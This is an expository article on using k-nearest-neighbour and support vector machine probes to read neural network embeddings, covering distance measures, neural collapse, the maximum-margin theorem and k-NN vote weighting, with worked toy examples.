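# Nearest-neighbour and support vector machine probes of neural network embeddings

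## Embeddings, distances and probes

Nearest-neighbour and support vector machine probes are simple classifiers that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained neural network to find out what that activity encodes. Before producing its output, a network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three marks a point in a room. A list of 512 marks a point in a 512-dimensional space, where distances and angles have the same definitions as on paper. If photographs taken at night land in one part of the space and daytime photographs in another, a simple classifier can tell night from day using the points alone, even if the network's training had nothing to do with the time of day.

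One such classifier is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which labels a point by a vote among its k closest labelled points. The other is the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest empty band around it.

### From input to embedding

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before it and computes a new one. In the standard form, which Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, write out in full, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function g. For an input x, the first two layers compute

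h₁ = g(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + b₂)

and the chain continues in the same way to the output. A common choice for g is the rectifier, max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, add a step called attention that mixes vectors from different positions in a text, but their layers still turn vectors into vectors.

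The numbers in a layer's vector are its activations. The embedding of an input x, written f(x), is the whole vector that a chosen layer produces for that input. An embedding is also called a representation, feature vector or hidden state.

A network has at least as many candidate embeddings as it has layers, so researchers have to choose one. In an image classifier, the output layer holds only one score per class, and the usual choice is the layer before it. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and their layers hold a grid of positions with many numbers at each. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each, about 100,000 in all. Pooling reduces these to 2,048 by averaging each number over the positions or taking its largest value. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier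 probes*, pooled ResNet-50's layers because probes on full layers can be impractically large. The early layers of another network, Inception v3, have a few million numbers each, and a probe on all the numbers in one layer would take up gigabytes of storage.

Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at every layer. To represent the text as a single vector, the common default is to keep the last token's hidden state. In a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's vector is computed from the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares this default with two alternatives. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only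 a few of them. Max pooling keeps the largest value across tokens in each coordinate, which preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers.

The evidence on which pooling rule is best is mixed. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than max pooling did in all three models tested. In *Measuring Concept Content*, the last token was best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling was best for social and governance content. The broadest comparison is *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The last token averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780. The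 gap was small because many of the concepts were so easy that every rule did well. On concepts of medium difficulty it was between 0.042 and 0.113, which is enough to change a conclusion.

The choice of layer also affects performance. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that an intermediate layer, often one near the middle of the network, beat the final layer in nearly every text task it examined. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance at about 0.44 of each model's depth. In a later sweep over ten depths, that layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer on average.

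### In what sense a layer is a projection

Writers often describe embeddings as geometric projections. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, a paper on checking a network's predictions against nearby training examples, wrote that a network's representations "project the input data in increasingly abstract spaces". In this literature, "projection" is used more loosely than in linear algebra, for a learned, nonlinear map from one space into another. In linear algebra, a projection is a linear map that changes nothing when applied a second time, such as the map from (x, y, z) to (x, y, 0). A network layer is generally not linear, because of g, and applying it twice may not be possible, since its output can have a different number of coordinates from its input.

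The comparison with a shadow is partly accurate, because differences between inputs can disappear. A rectifier maps both −1 and −5 to zero. Layers can also fold the input space. Suppose the input is a single number x and the first layer has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the next layer adds them, the result is |x|, so 3 and −3 both become 3. With two coordinates, the same construction maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one, an example that Montúfar and colleagues use to define folding. Later layers then compute the same result for points that differ only in the signs of their coordinates.

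Vicente (2019), in *The many faces of deep learning*, compares a neural network's transformation of its data to origami on an elastic material. The weights stretch and compress the cloud of data points, the biases shift it, and the nonlinear functions bend it. Every step is continuous, so none tears the cloud, but repeated stretching can still move two similar inputs far apart.

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured this folding in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*. They moved along a straight line between two inputs and recorded which units were on (positive) or off at each step. Without folding, the number of units that differ from the starting pattern only grows. If it shrinks, the path has doubled back. They proved that folding needs at least two hidden layers, which fits the |x| example. On images of handwritten digits, the share of paths between different digits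 that showed folding rose markedly in larger networks.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows most clearly how different two images can be and still produce nearly the same activations in a trained image network. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network's activations at a chosen stage nearly matched those for a real photograph. For late stages, the result often still looked like noise. People sorting these images into 16 categories scored close to chance, while the networks classified them as they did the originals. Two inputs with identical activations at one stage of such a network also have identical activations at every later stage. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues,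 2025) confirmed that images matched to the late layers of a single network remain unrecognisable.

The claim that layers discard differences needs correcting for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder-only transformers, two different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors, both at random initialisation and after training. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and they recovered the exact input text from the hidden states of all its tokens. The proof relies on smooth activation functions, so it does not cover rectifiers. It also does not cover weights rounded to a coarse grid. It guarantees only that the two vectors differ, possibly by very little, and two prompts with the same meaning may have vectors that are far apart.

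Probes measure how information is arranged in an embedding more than how much of it there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The image file printed as hexadecimal code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only someone looking at the picture would recognise the danger in time. A network's layers add no information about the input, but they can put existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

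### Two ways to measure closeness

The Euclidean distance between two embeddings u and v, each with n coordinates, is the straight-line distance:

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, its Euclidean distance from the origin. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so the nearest point by cosine similarity can differ from the nearest by Euclidean distance. For example, the Euclidean distance from (3, 4) is about 1.41 to (4, 3) and 5 to (6, 8). But (6, 8) lies in the same direction as (3, 4), so its cosine similarity to (3, 4) is 1, compared with 0.96 for (4, 3).

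The disagreement vanishes if every embedding is first divided by its own length. For vectors of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and both measures put the neighbours in the same order. *HSADML* (2022), a study of brain tumour images, uses this shortcut: it normalises the embeddings and then searches for neighbours by Euclidean distance.

Raw distances are not comparable across networks. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The typical spread along a coordinate was therefore several hundred times larger in Gemma, but this difference in scale alone is not evidence about what either model encodes.

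### The probing procedure

Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" for a classifier fitted to a network's layers, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A thermometer should not heat what it measures, and they made sure that fitting the probes never altered the network. The practice is slightly older than the name. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The procedure has five steps:

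1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay fixed from here on, which is all that "frozen" means.
2. Run a set of inputs through it and save the embedding of each at the chosen layer.
3. Attach a label to each embedding. The label can be any property of the input, including one that played no part in the network's training.
4. Fit the probe to one part of the labelled embeddings.
5. Score its predictions on the rest.

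If the probe predicts the property well on embeddings it was not fitted on, that kind of classifier can decode the property from them. Belinkov stresses that the score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as the network.

In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) used data from gas-filled particle detectors. They trained a network to tell protons from alpha particles, froze it, and took the 512 outputs of its pooling step as the embedding. They then ran 5,975 events from a different experiment through the network, labelled with three kinds of decay, and fitted SVMs to the embeddings of 80 per cent of them. Before fitting, they rescaled each coordinate so that none dominated merely because its values were large. They used the mean and spread of the fitting portion only, so that no information about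 the test events leaked into the probe. An SVM with a flat boundary classified 95.1 per cent of the remaining events correctly, and one with a curved boundary 96.2 per cent.

Always guessing the most common class would have scored 56.3 per cent. The flat-boundary SVM already reached 85.2 per cent on the same network before training, when its weights were still random. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the network's design, and training added about ten points.

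### Why these probes count as distance-based

A k-NN probe is literally distance-based. It has no parameters to train, so fitting it means storing the labelled points. It predicts by measuring distances to those points.

SVMs take more explaining, since they hold no vote among neighbours. An SVM places its boundary by distance, as far as possible from the closest points of each class. Its curved version uses a kernel, a function K(u, v) that scores how similar two points are, and every kernel of the usual kind brings a distance with it. *Classifying Network Data with Deep Kernel Machines* (2010) gives the formula:

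d(u, v) = √(K(u, u) − 2K(u, v) + K(v, v))

If K is the dot product u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ, this is Euclidean distance. So both probes depend on the relative positions of the points, though k-NN classifies a point using only its nearest neighbours, while an SVM fits one boundary for the whole space.

Local probes such as k-NN and global probes such as linear classifiers can differ widely in their scores on the same network. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested frozen image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with both k-NN and a linear probe (one whose boundary is flat, as a linear SVM's is). A network trained to fill in hidden patches of images scored 31.4 per cent with k-NN and 60.3 per cent with the linear probe. A network trained with a different method, DINOv3, scored 82.2 and 83.4 per cent. Any claim that image categories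 are decodable from the first network should therefore specify the classifier.

Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, but both probes run just as well on points with two coordinates. A toy data set of seven such points is enough:

| Class | Points |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) |
| B | (3, 1), (4, 0), (4, 3) |
| No label | q = (1, 3) |

Each point represents the embedding of one input. Classes A and B could be daytime and night-time photographs, and q a photograph whose time of day nobody recorded.

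## Why nearness in an embedding might mean something

A k-NN probe can work only if inputs with nearby embeddings tend to have something in common. The definition of a network doesn't guarantee this. There are several reasons to expect it from training, but each applies only to certain layers or kinds of network, and most concern only the classes the network learned to predict.

### A linear output layer

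An image classifier with C classes ends in a linear layer, which holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class. From the last embedding h it computes one score per class, called a logit:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct class.

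The output layer is linear, so the points in the preceding layer where two classes have equal logits form a flat surface. If a network classifies all its training images correctly, flat surfaces must therefore separate the classes in that layer. Any nonlinear transformation this requires has to happen before the output layer.

This is a good reason to expect a linear probe for the network's own classes to succeed on that layer, but images of one class may still lie far apart. Suppose class A has embeddings at (1, 0) and (1, 100), and class B at (−1, 0) and (−1, 100). The vertical line through the origin separates the classes perfectly. But the two points in each class are 100 apart, and each point is only 2 from a point of the other class. If each point takes the label of its nearest neighbour, all four labels are wrong.

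Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and with ten classes those differences depend on at most nine directions in the embedding space. If the embedding has 512 coordinates, images of one class can spread out along the other 503 directions without changing any prediction. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) notes that networks with identical decision boundaries can differ in whether their classes form tight clusters.

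### Neural collapse

In practice, image classifiers often end up much tidier than correct classification requires. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of network on seven standard image collections, and kept training long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. They named the resulting pattern in the last embedding neural collapse. Write μ_c for the mean embedding of the training images in class c, and μ_G for the mean over all classes. As training continues, four things happen together:

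1. The embeddings in each class converge on their class mean μ_c.
2. The class means, measured from μ_G, become equally long and equally spaced, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between every pair. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron.
3. Each output vector w_c lines up with μ_c − μ_G, and the two sets of vectors become proportional.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h in Euclidean distance.

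Hui and colleagues measure the first property with a ratio of squared distances:

V = (average of ‖h − μ_c‖² over the training points) / (average of ‖μ_c − μ_G‖² over the classes)

Papyan and colleagues use a related measure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Both measures are zero under full collapse. For the toy data set of six labelled points in the previous section, the class means are (0.33, 1) and (3.67, 1.33), and V is about 0.48.

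The fourth property follows from the others. Expanding the squared distance from an embedding to a class mean gives

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centred means have equal length. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the largest (μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G). Since w_c is proportional to μ_c − μ_G, that class also has the largest logit, as long as the biases account for measuring from μ_G. In the toy data, the unlabelled point q is 2.11 from the mean of A and 3.14 from the mean of B, so this rule assigns it to A.

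This is the strongest argument for reading embeddings by distance, because in a fully collapsed network, distance to the class means in the last layer determines the output. Papyan and colleagues also checked this on test images. As training went on, the share of images that the network assigned to a class other than the one with the nearest mean fell towards zero.

### When collapse is partial

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four preconditions for collapse: the number of classes is at most one more than the number of coordinates, every class has the same number of examples, the labels are unambiguous, and training continues well past zero error.

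Unequal class sizes distort the pattern. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) review results showing that the angles between class means depend on class size, and that under severe imbalance the output vectors of the rare classes merge into one. They proved that the symmetric arrangement returns if the loss is averaged first within each class and then across classes. Their proof treats the embeddings as free variables that training can place anywhere, whereas a real network has less freedom.

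Whether neural collapse emerges also depends on the training algorithm. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers over about 3,900 training runs. Collapse emerged with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. This is less of a problem for a k-NN probe than it sounds. In a small ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, AdamW left within-class variability five times as high as Adam did, but still 97 per cent below its starting value. The symmetry of the class means and their alignment with the output vectors were disrupted more, but a k-NN probe depends less on those than on tight clusters.

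Many networks never train for long enough, or on an easy enough task, to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps, either in a ResNet-50 on two image collections or in BERT-Base, a language model, on two text collections. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the spread within a class averaged 0.00075 times the length of the class mean on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but about 0.33 times elsewhere in the study.

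The embeddings of new images do not collapse, even when those of the training images do. Hui and colleagues trained several networks on five image collections, and the variability of the test embeddings never became negligible. With more training images, test variability fell while training variability rose. A probe is scored on inputs it was not fitted on, so the test embeddings are usually the relevant ones.

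Incomplete collapse often helps a probe. Hui and colleagues describe a network that learns only to tell animals from objects, using images from ten finer categories, five of each. If every image landed on one of two points, no probe could identify the finer category more than 20 per cent of the time, because each point would hold five categories. In their experiments, checkpoints with more collapse also did worse after further training on the finer categories. Full collapse makes distance meaningful for the training labels but removes all other information, so a probe for any other property relies on the variation that remains when collapse is incomplete.

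### Collapse in language models

A language model can be seen as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, and it violates all four preconditions. Wu and Papyan trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. It has 29,233 distinct tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in the models' embeddings, which was at most 1,024. The labels are also ambiguous. More than half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Identical contexts have identical embeddings, so they cannot converge on the means of two different next tokens.

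Wu and Papyan nevertheless found that language models moved towards collapse as they grew larger and trained for longer. Variability within each next-token class fell, and the models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest class mean, but the class means never lined up with the output vectors.

Larger pretrained models remain far from collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured the second-to-last layer of 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, where they accounted for 69 per cent. This share showed no consistent trend with model size.

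Abrahao argues that this variance is stored context, and proves that some of it has to be there. Take two tokens a and b that compete for the same slot. The log-odds between them are (w_a − w_b)·h, so if the odds change with the context, h must change too. For such a pair the bound is

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where D is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, q is the average probability of a given that the next token is a or b, I is the information that the context carries about which of the two it will be, and R is the greatest length that w_a − w_b may have. The bound is loose. Abrahao tested a sharper version, on the variance of the log-odds, in 286 token pairs. It held in all of them, but the median variance was 21 times the minimum. The result rules out full collapse without accounting for the amount of spread.

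Abrahao also rules out one common piece of evidence for collapse. Any set of C equally long vectors centred on their mean has an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(C − 1), whether or not the vectors are equally spaced. Testing for equal spacing requires measuring how much the individual cosines vary, which Papyan and colleagues did.

If nearness in a language model does not simply track the next token, it could track meaning. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with artificial languages. In the simplest, each input named a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had more similar embeddings, even though nothing in the labels marked a red circle as more like a red square than like a blue star.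 Later this structure faded and the embeddings moved towards the arrangement that neural collapse predicts, especially in larger models. Distances can thus reflect properties that the loss never rewarded, but in this setting only for a time. In real models, Abrahao found that the grouping of tokens into broad categories peaked early, declined, and then partly recovered in four of six sizes of Pythia.

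### The maximum-margin theorem

Another argument concerns the position of the output layer's boundary. Many boundaries can separate the same two classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent approaches. Let h₁, …, h_N be fixed vectors with labels y_n of +1 or −1, and let training minimise the logistic loss

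L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y_n w·h_n))

The theorem assumes that some flat surface through the origin separates the classes, that the step size is small and constant, and that the loss includes no penalty on large weights. It also holds for other smooth losses that fall towards zero exponentially. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y_n ŵ·h_n ≥ 1 for every n, and ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that an SVM without a bias term would choose.

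The loss never reaches zero, so w keeps growing. As it grows, each point's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−y_n w·h_n), so the contributions of points far from the boundary vanish soonest. Eventually only the closest points move w, and w becomes a weighted sum of them, which is the form of an SVM's solution.

Convergence is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction usually falls only as 1/log t, so halving the error that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps.

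The theorem applies to a network's last layer if the embeddings that feed it stay fixed, because that layer is then an ordinary linear classifier. Soudry and colleagues prove a version for more than two classes. In normal training, the embeddings move at every step, so the best separator moves too. Soudry and colleagues also extend the result to a single weight layer inside a deep network, but only if all the other layers are frozen and the rectifiers eventually stop switching on and off. The optimiser also matters, since Adam reached zero training error in their experiment but settled on a different boundary. The theorem doesn't cover training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found necessary for collapse in practice.

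*Position* (2026) describes how, in 2020, Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin tendency to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. That margin depends on the weights of all the layers together and does not determine the distances within any single layer.

Even on fixed embeddings, the theorem concerns only the boundary, and the points do not move. For the four points at (±1, 0) and (±1, 100), the maximum-margin separator is the same vertical line as before, and every point's nearest neighbour still has the wrong label. The theorem supports using an SVM on last-layer embeddings, since the SVM's boundary should resemble the network's own. It supports k-NN only if the classes have also collapsed, in which case Papyan and colleagues show that the maximum-margin classifier also picks the nearest class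 mean.

### Distance in the loss

Contrastive and metric-learning methods train a network on distance directly. A common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, takes an input with embedding u, a partner with embedding u⁺ that should be close to it, and other inputs with embeddings v₁, …, v_m:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, u⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(u, u⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(u, v_j)/τ) ) ]

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.1 and a single other input, the loss is 0.69 if the partner and the other input both have a cosine of 0.5 with u. It drops to 0.02 if the partner's cosine rises to 0.9. Training therefore pulls partners together relative to other inputs.

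What nearness means then depends on which inputs are treated as partners. In image training, the partner is usually another version of the same photograph, cropped or recoloured. A network that learns to place recoloured copies together is less likely to encode colour in its distances, so a k-NN probe for colour may fail. If the partners are images of the same class, the outcome resembles neural collapse. Li and colleagues proved that class-balanced contrastive losses reach their minimum at the same symmetric arrangement.

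Next-token training rewards the dot product between an embedding and the output vector of the correct token, not the distance between embeddings. Suppose tokens a and b have output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The embeddings (2, 0) and (20, 0) both favour a, with probabilities of 0.88 and almost 1, while (0, 2) favours b. Yet (2, 0) is 18 from (20, 0) and only 2.8 from (0, 2). Cosine similarity correctly places the two embeddings that favour a closer together in this example, but the loss does not compare two contexts by cosine either.

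Distances between contexts can still become meaningful indirectly. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis describe earlier theoretical work in which contexts that share several possible next tokens end up with similar embeddings. But this requires the same context to appear with different continuations, and long contexts almost never repeat.

### Distances to prototypes

In *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) proposes that ordinary networks favour distance-based representations without any such loss. Oursland interprets a small activation as a sign that the input is close to a learned prototype μ, whereas the usual interpretation is that a large activation means a feature is strongly present. A unit that computes |w·x + b| fits Oursland's interpretation, because its output is zero on a flat surface and grows with the distance from it.

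Oursland tested the idea on MNIST with small networks of two linear layers, running each design 20 times. Some designs applied a second rectifier or absolute value to the class scores, so that no score could be negative, and chose the class with the largest score. Others also negated these scores, so that they chose the class whose score was smallest before negation, as they would if the scores were distances.

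| Function applied | Ordinary scores | Largest value wins | Smallest value wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 96.6% | 56.3% | 96.5% |
| Absolute value | 95.9% | 96.0% | 92.3% |

The rectifier networks fit the hypothesis, since accuracy collapsed when the largest value determined the predicted class and recovered when the smallest did. The absolute-value networks showed the opposite pattern, which Oursland acknowledges complicates the interpretation.

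The rectifier result has a simpler explanation. A rectifier that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient and stops learning. When the class with the largest score is the prediction, about nine in ten training images push any given class score down towards this state, whereas flipping the sign makes the same images push it up. The absolute value has no region of zero gradient, so it is the fairer test, and the distance version did worse on it.

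Even if the hypothesis were true, it would give k-NN only limited support, because it concerns the distance from an input to a prototype, whereas k-NN compares two inputs. Two inputs on opposite sides of a unit's zero surface can have the same activation and still be far apart in the layer below. The experiments do not cover deeper networks or language models.

### What this leaves for middle layers

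Each of these arguments applies to a particular layer of the network. Linear separability and the maximum-margin theorem concern the layer that feeds the output, where Papyan and colleagues also measured collapse. A contrastive loss acts directly only on the layer whose embeddings it compares.

Some of the structure may also appear in earlier layers. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They call this result preliminary. In the artificial languages of Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, the arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, while similarity by colour or shape could remain visible in earlier layers.

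But training does not require distances in a middle layer to mean anything. The next layer can amplify a direction along which the embeddings barely differ and ignore one along which they differ greatly. Rescaling the coordinates can therefore change every distance without changing the output, provided the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. Continuity guarantees similar outputs only for embeddings that are close enough together, and a new input's nearest labelled example may be much too far away for that guarantee to apply.

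A high k-NN score in a middle layer is therefore an empirical finding about one network and one property. A low score there is weak evidence that the information is missing, since later layers may use directions that contribute almost nothing to the distance.

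## How a k-nearest-neighbour probe works

A k-NN probe makes a prediction in five steps:

1. Run the labelled inputs through the frozen network and store each embedding with its label. The stored set is the probe's bank.
2. Normalise the embeddings, usually by dividing each by its own length. This step is optional, but after it Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbours.
3. Run the test input, called the query, through the same network, normalise its embedding in the same way, and compute its distance to every embedding in the bank.
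4. Keep the k closest.
5. Count their labels. The most common label is the prediction.

The probe's score is the share of queries it labels correctly. To predict a number instead of a class, the probe averages the neighbours' values.

The query must not be in the bank. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) used the same images as bank and queries for several image collections, so it excluded each query from its own search. Otherwise every image would have been its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, and a probe with k = 1 would have scored 100 per cent. Testing each point against all the others is called leave-one-out evaluation.

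In the toy data set, the unlabelled point q = (1, 3) has these neighbours, in order of Euclidean distance:

| k | Point added | Class | Distance from q | Votes for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | A | 1.41 | 1–0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | A | 2.00 | 2–0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | B | 2.83 | 2–1 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | B | 3.00 | 2–2 |
| 5 | (0, 0) | A | 3.16 | 3–2 |
| 6 | (4, 0) | B | 4.24 | 3–3 |

The prediction is A for k = 1, 3 and 5, though A's share of the vote falls from 100% to 60%. The vote is tied for k = 4 and k = 6. Tomek (1976) notes that k is usually odd for this reason. An odd k prevents ties between two classes but not among three or more.

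### Weighting the votes

In a plain vote, the fifth neighbour counts as much as the first. Many probes instead weight each neighbour by its cosine similarity to the query. If s_i is the similarity of neighbour i, class c receives

score(c) = Σ exp(s_i / T)

where the sum runs over those of the k neighbours that belong to class c. The temperature T sets how quickly the weight falls with similarity. A very small T makes the nearest neighbour decide alone, and a very large one brings back the plain vote. At T = 0.07, the most common setting, a drop of 0.1 in similarity divides a neighbour's weight by about four.

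The choice can reverse a prediction. Cosine similarity is undefined for (0, 0), which has no direction, so only five labelled points remain in the toy data:

| Point | Class | Cosine similarity to q | Weight relative to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | A | 0.949 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | A | 0.894 | 0.46 |
| (4, 3) | B | 0.822 | 0.16 |
| (3, 1) | B | 0.600 | 0.007 |
| (4, 0) | B | 0.316 | 0.0001 |

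With k = 5, the plain vote goes to B by three to two. The weighted vote goes to A by 1.46 to 0.17.

The temperature of 0.07 comes from *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), which used the same value in its training loss and set k to 200. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced the DINO family of image networks, kept 0.07 without tuning it and found that k = 20 consistently worked best.

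Most papers from 2026 still use T = 0.07, but they set k differently. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) fixed k at 20 for all the networks it compared. *CODI* (2026) tried 10, 20, 100 and 200 and reported the best score, and *A Mixed Diet* did the same with five values from 5 to 100. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) used a plain vote and reported the better score from k = 10 and k = 20. *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) tuned both k and T for each network and data set.

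A temperature taken from earlier work does not suit every network. If all of a query's neighbours have similarities between 0.98 and 1, the largest weight at T = 0.07 is at most about a third larger than the smallest, so the weighted vote is close to an unweighted one.

The same weights work when an input can have several labels. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) classified microscope images of proteins, many of which occur in more than one part of the cell. The probe added up the neighbours' weighted label vectors, rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1, and predicted every location that scored above 0.5.

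### What the score measures

A k-NN score measures how pure the labels are near a typical query. It requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary between classes, which can be curved or broken into separate pieces.

A k-NN probe can classify points whose labels follow an exclusive-or pattern. In one example, 25 points lie within 0.1 of each of four centres. The clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to class A, and those around (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to class B. Points in the same cluster are at most 0.2 apart, and points in different clusters are at least 1.8 apart. Each point's 24 nearest neighbours are therefore the other points in its cluster, which share its label, so leave-one-out k-NN scores 100 per cent for any k up to 24.

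No straight line can classify more than 75 per cent of these points correctly. If we take one point from each cluster, the segment joining the two A points crosses the segment joining the two B points near the origin. A line with both A points on one side and both B points on the other would need the crossing point to be on both sides, which is impossible, so every line misclassifies at least one of the four points. The 100 points divide into 25 such groups, so every line misclassifies at least 25 points. The line x + y = 1 achieves 75 per cent, because it separates the cluster at (1, 1) from the rest and misclassifies only the cluster at (−1, −1).

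An embedding could have this arrangement if one coordinate separated day from night, another separated indoors from outdoors, and the label marked photographs taken either indoors by day or outdoors by night. A high k-NN score would correctly indicate that the label is decodable, but no single direction in the space would correspond to it.

A nearest-neighbour probe can also fail where a linear probe succeeds, so neither is simply a stronger version of the other. For the four points at (±1, 0) and (±1, 100) in the previous section, a straight line classified every point correctly, while the nearest neighbour always gave the wrong label.

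Wu and colleagues preferred k-NN because they saw no reason why features learned on one task should be linearly separable for another. Their training loss also compared embeddings by cosine similarity, so k-NN used the same distances that training had adjusted. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, k-NN scored 80.8 per cent on their embeddings and a linear SVM scored 75.4 per cent. The second reason is much weaker for a network whose training did not use distances between embeddings.

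### The Cover and Hart bound

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, compared the 1-NN rule with the best classifier possible. Even that classifier makes mistakes if inputs with the same embedding can have different labels. Its error rate, R*, is called the Bayes error. Cover and Hart proved that, as the number of labelled points grows without limit, the error R of 1-NN on two classes satisfies

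R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

so it is at most twice the lowest achievable error.

Lecture notes by Davenport and Romberg (2017) give a short derivation. With enough data, the nearest neighbour lies so close to the query that both have practically the same label probabilities. Suppose 90 per cent of inputs at some point in the space have label A and 10 per cent have label B. The best classifier always answers A there and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The 1-NN rule is wrong whenever the query and its neighbour have different labels, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

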